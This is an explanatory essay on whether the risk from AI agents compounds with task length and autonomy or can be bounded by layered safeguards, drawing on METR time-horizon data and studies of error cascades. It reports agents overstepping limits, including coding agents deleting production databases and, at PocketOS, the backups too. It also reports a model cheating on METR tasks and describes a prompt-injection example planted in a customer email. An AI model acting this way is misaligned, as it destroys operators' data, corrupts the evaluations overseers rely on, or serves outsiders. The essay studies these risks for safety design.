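# Does the risk from AI agents compound with autonomy, or can layered containment keep it bounded?

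## What would it mean for an agent's risk to compound or to stay bounded?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop, using tools that affect files, services or people. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent edits a record or sends an email itself, then reads the result and picks its next action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. As companies let agents work for longer, with more tools and less supervision, some people think every added step and tool multiplies the risk, while others think several safeguards used together can keep it within a known limit.

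Suppose a furniture retailer sets an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent merges duplicate entries, opens customers' emails to look for new addresses, and writes the changes. Task length here is the number of dependent steps, perhaps ten for one customer and several hundred for a morning's batch. Researchers also measure task length by the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing the number of steps with the amount of text a model can take in at once. A task may need hundreds of steps but very little text in view at any moment.

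Autonomy is how long and how widely the agent acts without a person approving its steps. The retailer might have a clerk approve every merge, or it might check the results once a month. Tool breadth is the number and kind of tools, accounts and permissions the agent can use. Permission to read the database is separate from permission to delete from it, and access to the mailbox adds more permissions.

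Access to the mailbox also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. A customer's email might contain, below the new address, a line telling the agent to forward the whole customer list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such attacks are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. One precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The retailer could give the agent a copy of the database on a machine with no connection to the live one, and have a clerk transfer the approved changes.

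Agents have already damaged live databases. Replit's AI coding agent was doing development work when it deleted data from a production (live) database. Fortune reported in *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) that the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving data recovery. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, along with all the volume-level backups. The agent did this with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that the agent was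 doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials, and that the incident ended well thanks to the provider.

The word "risk" covers at least three quantities: the chance that the task fails, the chance that the agent does harm, and the size of the worst harm it can do. Each can change without the others. The retailer's agent might give up with half the duplicates still in place, which is a failure but harms nobody. Or it might merge every duplicate correctly but send the customer list to a stranger in the process.

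### Who holds which view

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. They sort agents into five levels according to who controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, then which tool to use and with what inputs, then whether to continue the loop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They examined how more autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it both helps and harms some, such as efficiency, but increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. On safety, they argue that operations that look harmless individually can combine harmfully, and that an agent can create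 processes outside the scope its guardrails were given. They did not measure rates of harm, so they can argue that risk rises with autonomy but not how quickly, or whether it levels off.

Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. They accept semi-autonomous agents, partly because developers of such agents still control what code the agent can reach. But their boundary for full autonomy is slightly unclear. Their table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, whereas their text reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do so beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that writes programs inside a sandbox is therefore forbidden according to the table, but permitted according to the text if the sandbox holds. Their historical example is also compatible with the opposing view. In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet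 missiles. People exposed the error by checking different warning systems against one another, so the example supports having more than one safeguard as much as it supports relying on human judgement.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, or layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Microsoft's security team, in *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, recommends four layers: the model's own training, runtime protections such as content filters, the application's permissions and workflows, and the way the product explains itself to users. The team puts most weight on the application because its builders fully control it and can make it refuse an action whatever the model proposes. The team also writes that every additional tool gives attackers another way in, and that risks "compound quickly" as autonomy and tools increase. Microsoft's separate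 design guide, *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk*, says that autonomy amplifies risk, and that layered defences and clear accountability let organisations scale up their agents. Microsoft sells many of the products the guide recommends, though that is no reason to dismiss the advice. Neither text gives a figure for how fast the risks compound or how much the layers reduce them.

The six cyber agencies have less confidence in the layers. They too recommend overlapping controls, and isolation to limit the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from one failure can spread. But they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Support for layering extends well beyond software vendors. The International AI Safety Report also recommends combining measures so that each makes up for the weaknesses of others, as the German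 research centre DFKI noted in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Almost everyone in this debate accepts some of both views, so it matters what exactly they think compounds and what they think stays bounded.

### The arithmetic of independent steps

The compounding view usually starts from a short calculation. Let q be the chance that any one step fails, and suppose that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next. A single step succeeds with probability 1 − q, and all n steps succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

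P(at least one failure in n steps) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, the numbers run as follows.

| Steps | Chance of no failure | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that the last step brings the first failure | Expected number of failures if the agent carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.91% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.50% | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.007% | 5 |

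If each step has a 1% chance of failure, each extra step multiplies the chance of a clean run by 0.99, so survival decays exponentially. Over the first few steps, the chance of at least one failure is close to the number of steps times the chance of failure per step. Ten steps give 9.6%, compared with 10% by that estimate. The curve then flattens towards 100%, because an extra step can bring the first failure only if every earlier step went well, which becomes less and less likely. "Multiplicative" is therefore a fair description of survival but a poor one of risk, since doubling a run from 500 steps to 1,000 raises the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. The expected number of failures keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps if the agent carries on after going wrong.

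Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a well-known version of the argument early in 2025. He said that an error rate of 1% over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", as reported in Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. The formula supports his pessimism about the plan as a whole, since the chance of 5,000 clean steps is less than one in a billion trillion. But the chance of success shrinks by 1% at every step, whereas a balance earning compound interest grows without limit.

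The result also depends heavily on q, the error rate per step. If q falls from 1% to 0.1%, the run length at which failure is as likely as success grows about tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, and a 500-step run fails about 39% of the time instead of nearly always.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next step given no failure so far, stays constant, which gives a run a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. The second is that steps fail independently of one another. The third, needed if the formula is to describe whether the whole task succeeds, is that one failed step ruins the task, with no chance to notice and repair the mistake. Real agents can violate all three. Chen and colleagues call independent error "a useful null model", a baseline for comparing real runs, and do not regard it as an empirically confirmed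 law.

### What "compounding" can mean

People use "compound" to make three different claims, and the formula captures only the simplest, accumulation, which means that more steps give more chances to fail. Accumulation needs no interaction between errors, and it occurs in any process where each step carries some risk, such as a clerk typing in addresses. The failure rate per step is uncertain, and so is whether it stays constant. Researchers can investigate both by running the same agent on tasks of many lengths. If the rate is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as the number of steps increases. If the line flattens, that would mean an agent that gets through the early steps is less likely to fail at each later one.

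Another claim is that errors cascade, meaning that one error raises the chance of the next. For example, if the retailer's agent misreads a column of customer numbers as postcodes early on, every later merge contains the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues describe cascading errors of this kind in multi-step agents, and the cyber agencies describe a hypothetical system in which one agent invents a result and the agents downstream accept it as true.

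If a cascade raises the error rate in the 69-step run from 1% to 5% after the first mistake, the chance of at least one error is still 50%, because nothing changes before that mistake. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.69 to about 1.45. A cascade therefore makes failed runs worse and recovery rarer, and counting clean runs would not detect it. The obvious test is to plant an error partway through some runs, leave others alone, and compare what follows. Logs that show failures clustering together are weaker evidence, because a hard stretch of the task could produce the same pattern.

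The third claim is that an agent with more reach, meaning access to more systems, can do more damage. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that has access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner, but could also empty the account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Reach can be independent of the number of steps. PocketOS lost its database and its backups in one call, which a formula that counts steps does little to explain. Evidence on reach comes from widening the permissions while holding the task fixed, and from the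 size of losses in real incidents.

### What "bounded" can mean

Calling risk "bounded" can mean two things, and the two claims fail in different ways. One is that each action rarely causes harm. Layers help by stopping dangerous actions before they take effect, and if the layers miss independently of one another, their miss rates multiply, which can make the remaining risk very small. Even a small risk per action accumulates. Suppose the retailer's agent leaks customer data in one action out of a million. A 500-step batch then carries a 0.05% risk of a leak, which most managers would accept, but a thousand such batches carry a risk of about 39%. A low rate per action therefore keeps the total risk low only if the amount of work is limited.

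A low rate of harm also takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. By the same formula, an agent whose true rate of harm is r gets through n actions without incident with probability (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% when n reaches about 3/r. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million actions without harm. The actions must also resemble those the agent will meet in use, which is hard to arrange when attackers pick the emails it reads. The layers should be judged by their joint miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that every layer lets through. Testing each layer on its own cannot establish this rate, because the layers may miss the same actions.

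The other claim is that the loss is capped whatever the agent does. A loss cap is an upper limit on the harm an agent can do, set by its permissions, budget and environment. The retailer could let its agent edit at most 200 records a day, block it from deleting anything or sending email, and keep an untouched copy of the database elsewhere. Even if the agent were wrong at every step, or an outsider controlled it, it could damage no more than 200 records a day. If P is the chance of harm in a run and L is the loss cap, the expected loss cannot exceed P × L. Since P never exceeds 1, the loss is at most L even when harm is certain. Risk can therefore compound and still be bounded, so a 500-step run that is almost sure to contain an error may still be safe to start. A run with a tiny chance of harm but no loss cap is harder to judge.

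Capping the damage each agent can do does not cap the total for a company. A thousand agents that can each change 200 records a day could together spoil 200,000, and a single planted email template might trigger them all. Testing whether a cap holds requires an audit of what the agent's credentials permit and determined attempts to escape the sandbox. Success rates are not enough, since one escape refutes the claim. Irreversible actions, whose effects cannot be undone by restoring the agent's own state, need particular attention, because restoring a database from a copy does not recall a customer list that has already been sent out. Backups must also be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted the database deleted them as well.

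## Does an agent's chance of failing grow steadily with the length of the task?

If a task's steps are independent and equally risky, an agent that reaches step 400 is as likely to fail there as it was at step 4. Agents do fail more often on longer tasks, but that alone does not show whether their hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step) stays constant, falls or rises along the way. A constant rate is enough to predict how often an agent will fail at any task length. Otherwise, using results from hour-long tasks to predict performance on week-long ones can badly overestimate or underestimate the chance of failure.

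### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

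METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR also counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the furniture retailer's morning batch would be one long task only if the later merges depended on the earlier ones.

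Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months. A year later, Cotra (2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had almost run out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

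*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that agents can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But length is not the only thing that makes a task hard for an agent. The new tasks are longer, and some are also more open-ended. One of these asked models to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

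The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

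Horizons on everyday work may also be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a separate index of model ability, so the ratios are rough, but they are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

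### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of METR's curves. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. He suggested that long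 tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and above 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would have left them at about 0.4% on the 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long.

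In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It has an extra parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, and with k at 0.6 it drops by about 24% each time the elapsed length doubles. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9.

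Ord gave up the constant hazard in February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that newer models had improved by lowering the hazard at all lengths, with little change in k.

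The two curves agree at the 50% horizon and diverge on either side of it.

| | Half-life (k = 1) | Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | Weibull, people (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at three times the horizon | 12.5% | 26% | 35% |
| Success at ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
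| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

For an agent with a given horizon, a declining hazard means fewer failures on very long tasks, but more on short ones, than a constant hazard would. Suppose a company has an agent with a ten-hour horizon and, as a precaution, gives it only one-hour tasks. The agent fails 7% of them if its hazard is constant, as with a half-life, and 16% if its hazard declines with k at 0.6.

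Newer models have also moved further from Ord's prediction that the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon. The slopes Zhao fitted to METR's data for ten leading models imply that the 80% horizon ranges from a quarter of the 50% horizon for Gemini 3 Pro to a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6.

The curves are little use at 99% reliability because they give very different horizons. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the half-life gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes and the Weibull curve gives 37 seconds. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which Hamilton found to fit slightly better than the Weibull. Its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". The human column is another reason for caution, because if the Weibull curve held even for very short tasks, people who succeed at half of all 90-minute tasks would reach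 99% only on tasks lasting about a twentieth of a second. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Why the decline may be an illusion

Hamilton's curve combines tasks of very different difficulty, which alone can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. In the first hour, an agent fails 8% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 29% overall. In the fifth hour, only 12% of the remaining attempts fail, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. About 95% of the attempts that get through the fifth hour are on easy tasks.

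Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and METR's results suggest that it matters a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks and failed in every run on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Its overall success rate near the horizon therefore depends at least as much on which tasks METR chose as on chance.

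The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily at other lengths. If the risk of failure per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed at about 21% of 30-minute ones.

Zhao worked out exactly how much a curve of success against task length can reveal. In Zhao's model each task has its own difficulty, Z, which multiplies the hazard throughout. The chance of completing a task of length t is

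exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the unit of time and k now describes the hazard within a task. Averaging over tasks gives the curve that METR sees. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can arise from any within-task shape of 0.6 or more, provided that the difficulties have a suitable spread. The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve and its own slope. Hamilton's values of k are therefore lower limits. A value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, and more data of the same kind could not narrow this down. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

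Hamilton's curve still describes METR's tasks despite Zhao's proof, and a company that gives an agent a similar mix of tasks can still use the curve to estimate how many will fail. But the curve is not evidence that an agent that has got through the first hour of a particular task is less likely to fail in the second.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times helps show whether an agent fails because some tasks are too hard for it or because of chance. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, two independent runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

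Zhao used this to estimate k. When two independent runs of a task must both succeed, the agent faces its hazard twice. A single run would face the same total hazard on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, which gives

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete two one-hour tasks as one two-hour task. The equally likely single task lasts 3.2 hours if k is 0.6 and 1.4 hours if k is 2. An analyst can therefore read k from the distance between the two curves.

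Zhao applied the method to two sets of runs published by METR. No model showed a clearly declining hazard in any of the main analyses. In the newer set, the intervals for nine of ten leading models included only rising hazards. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a k of about 1.9. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper under review that reached a similar conclusion from METR's data.

The nine-out-of-ten result is weaker than it looks. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which would make them agree more often and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the estimates still pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, they pointed to one for none of the ten models. In the older data set, the estimates still pointed to a rising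 hazard for all five leading models when comparing different batches, and for three of the five when using only timed tasks.

Even these estimates describe what happens within a task only if a one-hour task is as hard as the first hour of a two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it could easily be false. A two-hour coding job may begin with a larger codebase and longer instructions than a one-hour job, making an agent more likely to fail in the opening minutes. The success rate would then fall steeply with task length even if the hazard were constant within every task.

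METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can hardly test the assumption that each task is equivalent to the opening stretch of a longer one. Zhao proves that if success rates fall with length, a single survival curve will fit all of them, even if the assumption is false. Data that record only whether each run finished will therefore usually be consistent with the assumption, except in cases such as a longer task having a higher success rate than a shorter one.

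### Making the same task longer

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with arithmetic problems of adjustable length. A language model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number from one list and adds the next number from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are identical to the 24-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from the longer task around them. Each of the four experiments ran 100 new problems eight times each at every length. Zhao fixed the main analyses in advance, but kept the plans in private dated files rather than in an outside registry.

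| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 percentage points |
| Replication, original settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 |

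The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The extra errors came mostly towards the end of those 24 steps. In the replication with the recommended settings, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct after step 18 went wrong by step 24 when the problem ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

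Lengthening the lists reduced accuracy more than asking for more values did. When Zhao doubled the lists but asked Qwen3-8B for only 24 values, accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 values from the same lists lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, a tiny amount by current standards. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy fell by 16.9 points with the longer lists and by another 11.4 with the request for more values, although part of the second drop came from runs that produced no usable answer.

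The same experiments also test whether the hazard rises within a run, without needing the prefix assumption. If the hazard never rises on average, the chance of getting 48 steps right must be at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the pilot, the 48-step success rate was 49.5 percentage points below that square, and every later experiment also showed a shortfall. So on at least some of the problems, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b were more likely to go wrong in the second half than in the first. These results don't show whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, which would require step-by-step data on what follows an error.

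When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. A company could break up long jobs in the same way, but a person or a reliable check would have to confirm the result at each break.

These were small open models doing sums without tools or any feedback from the world. An agent that writes software can run its code, see an error message and fix the fault, which might lower its hazard as it goes. The experiments do not show how large the effect is for such agents. On the replication problems with recommended settings, the same method put k at 7.45 when it used only whether each run finished, and at 4.20 when it was applied within runs. The estimates from METR's runs may be too high for the same reason, though not necessarily by enough to bring them below 1.

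### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Across a mixture of tasks, failure grows with length but more slowly than a half-life would suggest. Within a single task, nobody has shown that the hazard falls, and there is some evidence that it rises. These findings support the compounding view's claim that longer tasks fail more often. The alarming figures for 500 or 5,000 steps also assume that every agent has a fixed error rate per step, which the findings do not support.

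A company can also make use of the unevenness between tasks. If an agent always fails at a third of the jobs near its horizon, retrying those jobs will not help, but testing the agent on each kind of job will show which kinds not to give it. Halving the length of every job is a less targeted precaution, and may make little difference where the difficulty comes from the kind of work.

Harm can increase even as the horizon rises. Suppose the horizon doubles and the company responds by setting tasks twice as long. The failure rate per task stays the same on either curve. But if the agent now takes twice as many actions per task, and each action is as likely to be harmful as before, the expected number of harmful actions per task doubles. Measuring how often agents take such actions requires other data, because METR scores only whether an agent completed the task.

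METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much an agent's measured success can depend on whether cheating counts. In June 2026 METR found that the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

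## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

An agent may go wrong more often late in a run because the work gets harder, because the long record of the run makes the model perform worse, or because earlier errors cause later ones. Researchers have begun to label runs step by step to look for these cascades.

### Errors come in clusters

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on many models. In 1,851 runs the agent worked through the command line, in 565 it fixed problems in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The command-line runs averaged 33 steps and the software runs 28, though some runs reached 200.

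Each step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the environment's response. A step counts as wrong if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is a mistake given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. For the software and command-line runs, the team also took labels for every other step from existing datasets and checked them.

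In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These figures look like evidence that errors snowball, but a simple model shows that they need not. Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let a be that chance after a right step and b the chance after a wrong one. The share of wrong steps, w, settles at the level where it stays the same from one step to the next:

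w = a(1 − w) + bw, which gives w = a / (1 + a − b)

The share of wrong steps, w, levels off at 4.8% in software work and 11.2% in command-line work, however long the run. If one mistake did not make the next more likely, the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%. Wrong steps are therefore about 1.6 times as common in software work, and about twice as common in command-line work, as they would be without this effect.

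| Chance that a step is wrong | Software | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 step after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| 2 steps after | 18.1% | 36.0% |
| 3 steps after | 9.8% | 24.3% |
| 5 steps after | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| Long-run average | 4.8% | 11.2% |

A cluster of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software work and 2.4 in command-line work. Clustering concentrates about the same number of mistakes in fewer runs, so more runs have none. In the model, 43% of 28-step software runs have no mistakes, compared with 25% if the same share of steps went wrong independently. For 33-step command-line runs, the figures are 17% and 2%.

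The model assumes that an agent is as likely to get out of a long cluster as a short one, which may be too optimistic. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 AI models with questions about videos, asked over several turns. The AI models dropped a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Part of the decline occurs because wrong answers tend to last longer on harder questions. If agents behave the same way, a few clusters will last much longer than the model predicts.

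### Why a short cluster can ruin a whole task

According to the model, an agent soon returns to taking correct steps. Yet Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. Recovery was also poor in *ReflectPO* (2026), where Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps on long tool-use tasks and fixed every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

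Each label covers a single step, but a mistake can affect the rest of the run. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent merges two different customers who share a name, then merges the next fifty duplicates correctly. The log shows one wrong step and fifty right ones, but the two customers still share a record. Steps that only read information can never count as wrong under the labelling rules, so an agent that has misunderstood a task can take many "right" steps while looking in the wrong place. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the final step was labelled correct, so anyone who checked only the end of the log would have missed the failure.

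Agents rarely catch their own mistakes unprompted. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When an agent did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. Without such a message, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning without an outside check.

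Feedback may also explain why results differed between the two kinds of work. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the poorer feedback from the command line. The tasks differ in other ways too, and the team calls its findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional" because they come from smaller samples.

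The most common mistakes were often consequences of earlier ones. Two AI models sorted 6,967 mistakes into categories and judged whether each was new or followed from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of the total, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as we would expect if mistakes led to more mistakes. But the two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so the figures for recovery from a first mistake exclude them.

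### Does the first mistake cause the next?

Differences in task difficulty alone could produce the pattern that Rahman and colleagues found. Suppose that 92% of runs are on easy tasks, where 1% of steps go wrong, that 8% are on very hard ones, where half go wrong, and that no step affects the next. Across all the runs, 3.1% of the steps that follow a right step would be wrong, compared with 40.8% of those that follow a wrong one. These are almost exactly the rates for software work. A wrong step would be followed by another more often only because it is more likely to have occurred on a hard task.

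In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), both GPT-5 and a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, succeeded less often in runs with execution errors. The errors may have hurt the models' chances, or the hardest problems may have led to both the errors and the failures. GPT-5 used a code interpreter to solve maths problems, and succeeded in 90.9% of the runs without an execution error and 61.5% of the runs with at least one. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct made execution errors in only 1.4% of its runs on visual problems. It succeeded in 16.2% of those runs and 73.8% of the rest.

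Controlled experiments can separate these explanations. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that matched common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

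The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text in the most likely way, because a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

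Making the models larger did not help with this. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was fully correct, so the length of the transcript was no longer a problem for them. But their accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors increased.

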